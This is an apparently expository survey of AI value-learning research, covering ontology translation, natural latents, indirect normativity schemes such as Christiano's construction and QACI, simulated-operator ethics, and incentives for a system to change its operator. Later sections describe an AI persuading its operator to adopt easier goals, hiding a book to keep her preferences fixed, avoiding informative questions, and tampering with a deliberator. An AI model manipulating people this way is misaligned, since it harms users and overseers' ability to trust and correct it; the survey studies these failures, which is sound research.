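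The theorems also need an exact translation, values that are linear in the features, and an AI model capable enough to represent everything the evaluator cares about. If she cares whether a mathematical proof is correct, the model has to represent whether it is. Lang and Forré leave to later work a version that tolerates small errors. Such errors could matter a lot, because in the worst case they can badly affect inverse reinforcement learning.

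### Concepts that form circles

Lang and Forré report no experiments, but other research bears on the assumption that a linear translation exists. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a test on a trained vision network. When the activations for a picture of an elephant are added to those for a picture of a pink ball, the sum closely resembles the activations for a picture of both. The same holds for photographs of a dog and a cat. We would expect this if the network represents each object by its own direction and adds the directions together.

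Some concepts have a different shape. According to *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circular loops, and the years of history as smooth curves. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, and Ana has a feature "it is Tuesday" that is 1 on Tuesdays and 0 otherwise. The linear function that points straight at Tuesday and equals 1 there also equals cos(360°/7), or about 0.62, on Monday and Wednesday. No linear function of the circle is 1 on Tuesday and 0 on all the other days, so if the network represents the day only in this way, Ana's feature has no exact linear translation.

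Lang and Forré base much of their optimism on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into many directions, ideally one per concept. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* (2026) still describes such methods as useful, provided that people remember their limits. A nonlinear reward function could handle the circle, but the theorems don't cover that case. None of this research tests whether a network's features translate into a person's beliefs as well as into the facts, and the friend example depends on both.

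### Variables that any good model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a variable in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduces the question with two people who make the same predictions about a series of numbers. One thinks of the numbers as rolls of a biased die, and the other uses a big, complicated neural network. The question is whether the die's bias must be somewhere in the network.

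The theorem concerns two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The two models must agree on how likely each combination of their values is. Each model must also have latent variables such that, once we know them, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. For example, the bias of a die mediates between two sets of its rolls, because the sets are independent once the bias is known.

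A variable satisfies *redundancy* if we can determine it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, since any small patch of the frame shows it. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can measure the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about how the molecules move in one portion by observing a distant one.

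Suppose Ana's latent variable satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that it is guaranteed to be a function of the system's latent variables, whatever those are, if and only if it is also redundant. The "if" part holds because X₁ and X₂ each determine the value of Ana's variable, so they have that value in common. The system's latent variables explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so they must determine the value too. The "only if" part holds because the system could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing in X₁ unexplained. It could equally use X₂. A variable that is a function of the system's latents in every case must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

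The conditions needn't hold exactly. If mediation fails by m bits and redundancy by r bits, the system's latent variables determine Ana's to within m + 2r bits. In an example from the paper, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second set nearly always has the same majority, and knowing the second set leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Mediation is exact here, so a model that contains the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

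This is encouraging for goals about physical things. De Blanc's paper opens with a system that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and then switches from classical to quantum physics. Temperature is close to a natural latent, so any model that explains what distant portions of a gas have in common must contain it in some form. The same is probably true of Soares's diamond, because any sizeable piece of a crystal is enough to tell whether the crystal is diamond. The system could then look for the variable that the pieces share, without needing a tool that recognises atoms.

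Ana's friend is a harder case. Let X₁ be the messages and X₂ the sightings by a neighbour who is always right. Suppose the friend is safe with probability 0.8, captured without faked messages with probability 0.1, and captured with faked messages with probability 0.1. Reassuring messages arrive exactly when the friend is safe or someone is faking them. The initial uncertainty about whether the friend is safe is 0.72 bits. The sightings remove all of it, but the messages leave 0.45 bits on average. The theorem then allows up to 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 bits of uncertainty about the friend's safety, which is more than the initial 0.72, so it guarantees nothing. The system could meet every condition with a latent variable that only records whether the messages are reassuring, which doesn't distinguish a safe friend from a captured one whose messages are faked.

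If nobody fakes the messages, they show whether the friend is safe as reliably as the sightings do, and the guarantee is perfect. Deception breaks the guarantee because faked messages don't depend on whether the friend is safe. The programmers could choose other pairs of observations that are harder to fake, but they would have to know which pairs those are.

The guarantee is also limited because many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observation alone, and the observations are independent once we know that quantity. The proven error bound also grows with the number of observations, so it is better to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two sets of 500 than as 1,000 separate observations. A trained network may not contain latent variables that explain everything two observations have in common. Even when the guarantee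 holds, it establishes only that a counterpart exists, so the system still has to find it and work out which of Ana's words refers to it.

Wentworth and Lorell give informal evidence that concepts often match. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what the words could mean. Engineers can merge parts of different neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. But Wentworth and Lorell don't check the two conditions on a trained network. Someone could do so by sampling many cases and testing whether each observation alone predicts the variable and whether the observations are independent given its value.

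Kosoy's bridge transform avoids the translation, but only if everything Ana cares about is a matter of which programs the universe runs.

### When nothing corresponds

Some concepts have no counterpart in any accurate model. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and who would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. The system's model contains no ghosts, but a method like de Blanc's would still return a number, because φ has to map every state of the new model to the old one.

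Abram Demski, whose posts gave Wentworth the name for the problem, replied that a matching rule imposed from outside is the wrong kind of solution, because people also have preferences about how their values should carry over to a new picture of the world. He argued that the system should learn a person's way of forming beliefs along with her values. If an AI is convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese and plans accordingly, someone who doesn't share that belief has no reason to trust the plans, even if the AI has her utility function exactly right. If she does trust the AI's model, a system that reasons from her starting point will come to trust it too, and can still use it to plan.

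Demski accepts that this sounds like a terrible idea if it means copying people's actual beliefs, but he means the beliefs they would endorse on reflection. People already sometimes value things that turn out not to exist. A woman who stops believing in ghosts may decide that she really wanted to honour her grandmother's memory all along, or that there is nothing left to want. The models of the world with and without ghosts don't determine which conclusion is right for her.

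## Using the modelled person's judgement instead of a utility function

The system could leave that decision to the woman who believed in ghosts. It would predict what she would conclude if she learned that ghosts don't exist and thought about it for as long as she liked, and act on that conclusion. This kind of extraction rule uses the operator model to predict Ana's answers to questions, rather than inferring her preferences from her past choices. Her considered answer becomes the system's goal.

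Soares thinks a "do what I mean" system may be enough for a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, but may not be enough if the operators don't know what they want. For example, Ana might ask for whatever she would want if she knew more and had more time to think. The system would then have to extrapolate from its model of her, perhaps towards what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person's general principles agree with her judgements about particular cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term *indirect normativity* for designs in which the programmers specify a way of finding the right values rather than the values themselves.

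### A goal set by a hypothetical Ana

Christiano gave a precise version of this idea in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He restated the idea in 2014 as "Specifying 'enlightened judgment' precisely".

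The programmers first collect a detailed record of what Ana perceives and how she responds, which we can write as pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. They then define H as the simplest process that fits the record:

H = the h with the smallest K(h) such that h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i,

where K(h) is again the length of the shortest program for h. If all goes well, H is a mathematical description of Ana, and it also gives her responses to inputs she never received.

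Next, the programmers describe an imaginary environment in which H can think. *Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, mentions a large amount of computing power and the ability to make virtual copies of oneself. The hypothetical Ana could spend centuries studying, running experiments on her computers and discussing the results with her copies. She then reports what the AI should value, and the AI pursues that. Her answer may still be a utility function, but she writes it herself, so no learner has to infer it.

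The AI can have a goal without running any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post that criticises the construction, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count those primes, but the definition is exact, and the prime number theorem gives an estimate of n accurate to about one part in 10³⁰. There is no such theorem about what people conclude after centuries of thought, but an AI could still be fairly sure that Ana wouldn't decide in favour of killing everyone, and that she would want it to keep options open until it had a better estimate.

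This approach avoids the problem with Ana's impatience, because the hypothetical Ana can look at her own choices between 6 now and 10 later and decide whether they are mistakes. The AI only has to predict what she would say, so it doesn't need a decision model that separates wants from errors. She could also study the AI's model of physics and decide what "my friend is safe" means in it.

The construction sidesteps the theorem that behaviour doesn't determine preferences, but it still makes the normative assumption that Ana's conclusion under these conditions is what she wants. The anti-rational Ana would presumably report the opposite of her values. Most people would still accept the normative assumption more readily than a formula for the "best explanation" of a brain. In the discussion of Ku's Metaethical AI under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, one reader liked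 Christiano's design because it commits the programmers to less about what morality is.

### When the simplest explanation isn't Ana

Christiano had already described two ways this kind of definition can fail. One appears in *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011): if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be little more than a description of the universe.

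For example, suppose it takes 10¹⁵ bits to describe Ana's brain directly, but only 10,000 bits to write down the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe and the place where her record is stored. The simplest process is "run the universe, find where x happens, and return what Ana does next". It fits every pair in the record. But the imaginary room with its enormous computers doesn't exist anywhere in the universe, so the process can't return an output for the one input we need it for.

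In the second failure, a simulator with far greater resources than Ana could reproduce her recorded responses perfectly, then answer the question about the AI's goal in whatever way suits it. This is Mu's trick against Kappa, applied to the definition of the operator. A longer record wouldn't expose the simulator, because the simulator gets every recorded answer right.

Penalising slow programs would count against a process that runs a whole universe to obtain one brain. However, it would also favour a crude copy of Ana that fits the record but takes shortcuts elsewhere, and such a copy might reason badly about anything new. Kosoy's physicalist agents are supposed to have no reason to take simulators like Mu seriously, but that depends on her unproved conjecture.

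### Replacing a question inside the world

Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, proposed the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), which uses the fact that the simplest explanation may be the universe. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake presents it as a way to give an AI a mathematically defined goal.

Suppose the programmers save a randomly generated million-bit file on Ana's computer in the morning. Ana spends the day at the computer and saves another file in the evening. The first file is the question and the second is the answer, although the question is meaningless and mainly serves as a marker. The AI's goal refers to what the second file would have contained if the first had been different. To work this out, the AI considers hypotheses about the whole world. In each one, it finds the question file, replaces it with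 a real question such as "What should the AI do?", follows the world through to the evening and reads the answer.

The AI has to find two pieces of data, and whoever was at the computer in the time between them serves as the operator, so nobody has to mark Ana in the world model. Inserting a new input into a universe also has a definite solution, at least in theory. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* defines a "carver", which splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, along with one function for extracting the corresponding data from other worlds and another for putting different data in its place.

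A carver could find the question in the wrong place. A sufficiently contrived function could "read" the million bits from the atoms of any rock, but it would have to contain most of those bits itself. A function that reads the real file can be much shorter, because it only has to specify where the file is and how the computer stores it. A long random file is therefore a good marker if the AI gives less weight to longer functions.

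Even so, according to the sketch, the extracting function will probably return garbage in the great majority of cases in other worlds. The answers from the carvings that work are meant to stand out from this noise. Suppose there are a million equally weighted carvings and the AI must choose between plans A and B. If 10,000 carvings work and all favour A, while the rest pick at random, the random votes will typically differ by only about 1,000, so A wins easily. But if the garbage favours B by just 51 to 49 per cent, it gives B an average lead of 19,800 votes, which outweighs the 10,000 for A. The scheme therefore depends on the garbage being unbiased.

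The replacement also has to leave the modelled world believable. If a backup of the original file exists on another machine, a modelled Ana who compares the two will discover that someone has switched the question. She may then reason about her situation in ways the programmers didn't expect. The programmers could tell her in advance that any message she finds in the file means she is in a hypothetical, and ask her to answer the message carefully.

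One day is a short time to settle what an AI should value, so Ana's answer can include a new question for another run of the same day. Each Ana reads the notes from the previous run, works for a day and writes notes for the next. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists this use of QACI as a form of long reflection, alongside locating the data and formalising the goal. No single Ana spends years alone, which should help keep her sane, but all progress has to be passed on through the notes. If each handover had a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a serious error, the notes would have only a 37 per cent chance of being free of such errors after 1,000 handovers, unless later Anas could find and correct them.

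Leake and Persson believe the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* fills in most of the critical details. But QACI has no check on the values of the person in the interval, so if she wanted as much diamond as possible, the AI would produce diamond.

### Whether deliberation ends well

Both proposals need a person who deliberates well and conditions that help her do so. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that choosing the conditions is already a choice of values. For example, leaving hunger out of the model would help the modelled person think more clearly and charitably, but the capacity to suffer is also part of the basis for empathy, and a hypothetical Ana who hasn't been hungry for three centuries might care less about people who are. The programmers also have to decide whose brain to use and how long to run it. The post argues that the question of how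 long to run the simulation simply replaces the question of what is right and wrong, which people have thought about for far longer.

This matters less if most reasonable conditions lead to the same values. According to the post, the right values might be so clear that nearly everyone who reflected for long enough would find them, but this isn't certain enough to risk the future on. If Ana's reflection stops at slightly different values, an AI that optimises hard for them could produce a very different world from the one she would have chosen.

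To save computation, a system might search directly for the moral arguments that would bring Ana, its operator, to a stable view. Soares worries that a powerful search for arguments that people approve of afterwards might find ones that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. Restricting the search to valid arguments would require a definition of validity, and asking Ana to label examples doesn't work well, because she will call an invalid but irresistible argument valid once she has read it. Asking a superintelligence to write a convincing paper about consciousness has the same problem. Persuasiveness is a fair sign of validity among ordinary papers, but it may stop being one when a search maximises it.

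Christiano's construction offers some protection because the programmers fix the hypothetical Ana's environment in advance, and the AI can't choose what she reads or send her anything. One reader suggested that the AI might still influence her if she tried to predict what it would do with each possible goal, since its behaviour would then affect her decision. Another answered that she shouldn't model the AI until she understands how to do so safely, just as she shouldn't run any other dangerous program.

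The modelled person can still go wrong on her own when she uses her enormous computers. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers an unconstrained search through all possible future worlds, similar to the search in Christiano's proposal. Some of those worlds would be terrible and still pass every test the searchers had written down, and anyone who inspected them closely would be drawn in. A large enough search would find such worlds even if no hostile designer had made them.

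Ana could let one copy of herself read a dangerous argument while a second copy, who hasn't read it, watches for signs of damage. This would catch a breakdown, but it would work less well against a gradual change of mind. Good arguments change people too, and the second copy can't always tell whether the first has learned something or been fooled.

We can list these failures in advance and would recognise some of the construction's outputs as wrong, which counts against it as a definition of what Ana values. Christiano claimed only that it was a goal unlikely to be terrible. That claim is easier to defend, because Ana may reflect badly about many things and still reject the worst outcomes.

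Predicting the result is a separate difficulty. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) studies tasks that people solve slowly, by analysing, looking things up and talking to colleagues. Its examples include medical advice and judging a criminal trial. Predictions for such tasks can be compared with the judgements people reach, but nobody will observe the end of a 300-year deliberation.

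Christiano's later scheme, in *implementing our considered judgment*, keeps the real person involved. A program answers questions by predicting what he would say, but each time there is a 1 per cent chance that it asks him instead. Over 10,000 questions he answers about 100, and since the program can't predict which ones, it has to be accurate on all of them. These checks test the program's predictions of his answers to individual questions, and it has to build his considered judgement from those answers.

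### Copying Ana or planning with her beliefs

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor compared three ways of using a model of a person in her sketch of a "value-learning sovereign", an AI that learns human values and acts on them independently. Once the AI has inferred the person's ontology, their utility function within it and how they behave, it can imitate them, search for the plan they would expect to turn out best, or translate their utility function into its own ontology and plan with its own beliefs.

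Suppose Ana has to get her friend out of the city. Left to herself, she would drive to a cousin's farm, which would work 70 per cent of the time. A system that imitates her does the same. A system that plans with her beliefs compares thousands of routes and finds a mountain road that she would expect to work 95 per cent of the time. She doesn't know that the captors watch that road, so it would really work only 30 per cent of the time. A system that plans with its own beliefs knows about the captors and finds a route that works 90 per cent of the time, provided it has translated "safe" correctly.

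Planning with Ana's beliefs is more useful when she can check an answer but couldn't have found it herself. In Taylor's example, an AI solves a large logic puzzle and the person can see that the solution works. The risk, as in the mountain road example, is that a more thorough search is also better at finding plans that exploit her mistakes.

Taylor concentrated on the third option because it is the only one that uses the AI's better predictions, but she was pessimistic about it. It would need something close to a complete cognitive science to model behaviour, and an extremely reliable translation between ontologies. She concluded that none of her models would do anything useful with superhuman intelligence.

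A critic replied that imitating Ana and planning with her beliefs both work well only if she can develop a world model as good as the AI's. If she can, she can probably also make plans as good as the AI's, so there is little reason to do anything except imitate her, unless the task is easier to solve some other way. This argument favours designs like Christiano's and Leake's, which imitate a person who has had enough time and computing power to build that world model.

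The critic also doubted that it makes sense to look for the goals behind imperfect behaviour. On this view, proposals that rely only on what a person would do avoid both that problem and ontology identification, and solving ontology identification wouldn't help to find those goals. Taylor mostly agreed, and said she would now look for a version of the second option that uses the AI's predictions but not its internal concepts. For example, the AI might tell the modelled Ana that the friend would be stopped on the mountain road, and let her reconsider. This would correct the mistakes that the AI can explain in her own terms, but she would still have to trust it to mention everything that matters.

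### Simulations that might be people

If an AI works out what Ana would decide by simulating her in detail, the simulation may have experiences. Soares mentions this possibility in a footnote but leaves the question aside. Bostrom calls the general danger "mind crime". In his example, an AI creates huge numbers of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology and destroys them when they have served their purpose.

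If the AI compared 1,000 versions of a 100-year deliberation, the simulated Anas would live for 100,000 years in total, not counting any copies they made of themselves. QACI could involve many more people, because its hypotheses describe whole worlds. An exact simulation of one day on Earth would include about 8 billion people, who would together experience about 22 million years of life, and the AI would repeat that day for every question.

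Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims conflict when the operator is simulated, because a more faithful simulation is a better guide to Ana's values but is also more likely to be someone it is wrong to confine or switch off.

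One proposed safeguard is a test that certifies some computations as definitely not people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called this a nonperson predicate. The test doesn't have to decide every case, because the AI could refuse to run anything the test doesn't clear. Nobody has such a test, and it would be especially unlikely to clear a model of Ana that can reflect for centuries.

The AI could also estimate Ana's conclusion without simulating her. People predict one another with far less computation than a brain uses, and nobody thinks that guessing a friend's order at a café creates another person. It is less clear that this works for a long chain of moral reasoning. If the estimate is good because part of the AI weighs the same considerations in the same way as Ana, that part may be similar enough to her to raise the question of whether the AI has created another person.

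Christiano has since considered replacing the hypothetical deliberation with a real one. The AI would keep people safe while they worked out what they valued, and they would eventually score what it had done. To discourage the AI from tampering with them, they would also score, at short intervals, how much of what they cared about had survived as they changed. The AI's utility would be the product of all these scores. With ten intervals at 0.99 and a final score of 0.9, the product is about 0.81. If the AI replaced Ana with an obedient copy during one interval, that interval's score would be 0, making the product 0, while the average of the ten interval scores would still be 0.89. Christiano sees many problems with this way of combining the scores. Using a real deliberation removes the need to simulate anyone, but the AI could tamper with the real Ana while she deliberates.

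## Keeping the system from changing the operator

An AI that learns from the real Ana can also change her, and its goal may give it a reason to. Soares explains how this could happen in his own design. The system's ratings of outcomes depend on its model of Ana, and a capable system will know this. If one of its actions would make her easier to satisfy, the system may rate that action highly because it leads to a future in which the system achieves her new, easy goals.

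The designers need a rule that lets the system influence Ana but does not reward it for making her preferences easier to satisfy. Forbidding the system to affect her at all would be too broad. Soares points out that any question it asks to resolve an ambiguity affects her in some way, so under such a ban it could never ask her anything.

### When persuasion beats asking

Suppose Ana has one of two goals, one easy and one hard, and the system considers them equally likely. If she has the easy goal, achieving it is worth 10, and if she has the hard goal, the best the system can do is worth 4. Working on the wrong goal is worth 0. The system can ask her which goal she has, or spend effort worth 1 persuading her to want the easy one.

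| Plan | Value by her later preferences | Value by the preferences she had |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then do what she wants | 7 | 7 |
| Persuade her to want the easy goal, then achieve it | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Guess that she wants the easy goal | 5 | 5 |

If the extraction rule E reads Ana's preferences after the conversation, the system will persuade her. Judged by the preferences she had before the conversation, persuading her is the worst of the three plans, because it is no better than guessing at finding out what she wanted and also carries a penalty of 1.

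Which goal the system persuades the human to adopt depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The post *optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men* describes a system whose objective adds up instructions of the form "maximise this utility function if the human agrees to it", one for each candidate function. Such a system does best when the human agrees to whichever function it can push highest, and rescaling the functions can change which one that is. Multiplying the value of the hard goal by 5 makes it worth 20, so the system will persuade Ana to want that goal instead. The post therefore suggests testing whether a learning process is honest by checking that the person's final values don't depend sensitively on the values the AI started with.

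Persuasion beats asking in this example whenever it costs less than 3, so it matters how easily an AI can change someone's mind.

### How well current systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

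The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the AI had to match the debaters' message length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. The advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information the AI can supply. In a separate study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

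These systems were told to persuade, so the studies tested their ability to persuade, not whether they would do it unprompted. A view about a policy is also easier to shift than a life goal. But Ana will talk to her assistant for much longer than the typical 14-minute conversation in the first study.

A rule against lying would still allow much of this persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's claims passed the accuracy threshold. A system could move Ana towards the easy goal by telling her only true things that favour it. According to the study's title, disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, but the incentive to persuade Ana comes from the scoring rule, and her programmers may not know there is any intent to disclose. It is less clear how much a detailed model of Ana would help the system persuade her. One study reviewed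 in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found that messages tailored to a person's psychology are significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

### Learning processes that the system can't rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of the system's actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

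Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) · R,

is the same for every policy π the system could follow, from any point onwards. The first sum runs over histories and the second over reward functions. Ana's case is riggable, because asking leads to an even mixture of the two goals and persuading leads to the easy goal for certain.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ settle the reward function, and the history is only evidence about which environment the system is in:

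P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking will bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent decides the career whenever the parents disagree.

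With a riggable process, the system may choose an action that is worse for every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point of reward by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father gives 1. Yet a child whose career was already settled, whether as a banker or a doctor, would lose 1 by asking her. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that it produces this kind of loss.

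They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent learned to avoid them and go directly to the money, because until it asked, it still gave half weight to the reward for being a banker. This behaviour was worth 4.9 by the agent's own estimate, but −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned by asking. An assistant with the same design would avoid any conversation in which Ana might say that she wants the hard goal.

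Unriggability alone doesn't prevent manipulation. The online discussion *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* mentions an AI that forces a person to answer a question at random. If the system has no earlier evidence about Ana's goal, a random answer has the same even odds as an honest one. The system would expect a value of 7 either way, but judged by the preferences Ana already had, acting on a random answer is worth only 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.5. If an honest conversation lowered the expected value by 0.5, the system would choose the random answer. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, warns that even a process of the form "have a prior, update it based on evidence" can allow manipulation.

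Armstrong and colleagues give a general method for making a process uninfluenceable. A system told to maximise the reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour has an incentive to write the note itself. It could instead maximise the reward that the person would have written if the system had never been turned on. It could still write its own note, but that note would be no evidence of what the person would have written. For Ana, the target would be what she would have said she wanted if the system had stayed off.

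The programmers must choose the hypothetical situation, and their choice largely determines which answer counts as correct. In the grid experiments, the hypothetical agent always went to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. The system also has to estimate what an Ana who never met it would say, which gets harder the longer she lives with it. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process that people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which is the symbol grounding problem again.

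### Treating the preference as a fixed fact

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the best-known version of the assistance game, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. The AI starts with a probability for each possible reward function and treats the person's actions as evidence about which one is correct. It assumes her preferences are already fixed, so in its model, none of its actions can change them.

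If the AI also has the right model of how Ana's answers arise, the learning process is uninfluenceable. The AI knows that after enough persuasion she will say "the easy one" whichever goal she has, so her answer would give it no information about her goal. It values persuasion at 4 and asking at 7, so it asks.

A wrong model of Ana's answers removes this protection. Suppose that a quick, leading question always gets the answer "the easy one", while a neutral conversation reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5. An AI that assumes Ana always answers truthfully expects 7 from the quick question and 6.5 from the conversation, so it asks the quick question and then works on the easy goal whatever she wanted. That goal is wrong half the time, and the average value is 5. The AI had no incentive to manipulate her, because its model treated her answer as already determined, but its leading question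 still misled it.

The incentive returns if the AI's predictions are better than its model of her preferences. M may learn that the leading question always works, while E still treats her answer as true. The system then expects 10 from the leading question, and it can find similar questions more reliably as M becomes more accurate.

Even if the system models Ana's answers correctly, it still assumes that her preference is fixed. If she wanted the hard goal for ten years and has wanted the easy one for a month, the system has to interpret both periods as evidence about a single preference. It may conclude that the past month was a lapse.

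### Judging the future by present preferences

The designers can allow for change in Ana's preferences if the system judges each plan, including its distant consequences, by the preferences she has when it chooses the plan. Bill Hibbard, and later Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, proposed versions of this for systems that might otherwise tamper with their own rewards. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the idea in "Embedded Agency" as part of the search for stable pointers to value. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a version for people in which the system learns a model of someone's preferences, freezes it, and scores everything with the frozen copy.

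This makes persuasion worth 4 again. But if the system updates the copy every day, a rule meant to remove the incentive to change Ana can create an incentive to keep her the same. Suppose Ana wants the easy goal today, and there is a 50 per cent chance that a book she is about to read will convince her to want the hard one. Tomorrow the system will serve whatever she wants then. By today's preferences, letting her read the book is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, while hiding it, with a penalty of 1, is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the system hides it.

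The designers could have the system plan as if it would always serve Ana's current preferences. It would then have no reason to hide the book, but its plans would rest on a false prediction of its own behaviour. It might start a project that suits her now and abandon it when her preferences change. If the designers never update the copy, the system predicts its behaviour correctly, but it keeps serving the preferences Ana had on the day they made the copy, even if she no longer holds them.

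### Ignoring effects that run through the operator

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more general method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. A person's preferences and political beliefs are examples. A *path-specific objective* counts the effects of an action on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part. To score an action a, the system computes

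E[ U | the system does a, but Z is as it would have been under a default action ],

where U is the total reward and Z is the delicate part. The actions may still change Z, but the system gets no credit for the change. This is how the method gets around Soares's objection to banning all influence. The system can ask Ana a question, even though the question affects her, because the value of asking comes from the information and not from the effect.

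In a small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. It adapts to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to bring them about. (It also has no reason to help the person out.)

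The designers have to decide what Z would have been without the system's action. They can simulate a harmless default policy, use a rule for how Z usually develops, or hold Z at its present value. The last option is the same as using the frozen copy of Ana's preferences, so judging by present preferences is a special case of this method.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested it in a simulated recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. The users' preferences drifted under ordinary training, and drifted more slowly with any of the three defaults, with little loss of accuracy in the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

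Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. But they also say stability could fail, for example if the content a user finds most interesting happens to be what would radicalise them. Proving that a system is stable is an open problem. Stability seems particularly doubtful for Ana, who may hear from one assistant more often than from anyone else.

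The method is also hard to apply. Experiments can't establish path-specific effects over more than one time step, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also need a causal diagram with Ana's preferences as a separate part, which brings back the problem of drawing boundaries in a learned world model. If they mark her preferences as delicate but not her beliefs, the system could still gain by deceiving her.

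### When preferences change legitimately

All of these remedies take as their standard either Ana as she is today or Ana as she would be if the system had never influenced her. But people also change for good reasons, and sometimes they want help changing. Part of a therapist's or teacher's job is to change some people's preferences.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the person's state of mind as something the system's actions can affect. At each step the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a leads to new states s′ and θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each θ has its own reward function. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have.

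In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure is worth 100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system will convert him if it has three or more steps.

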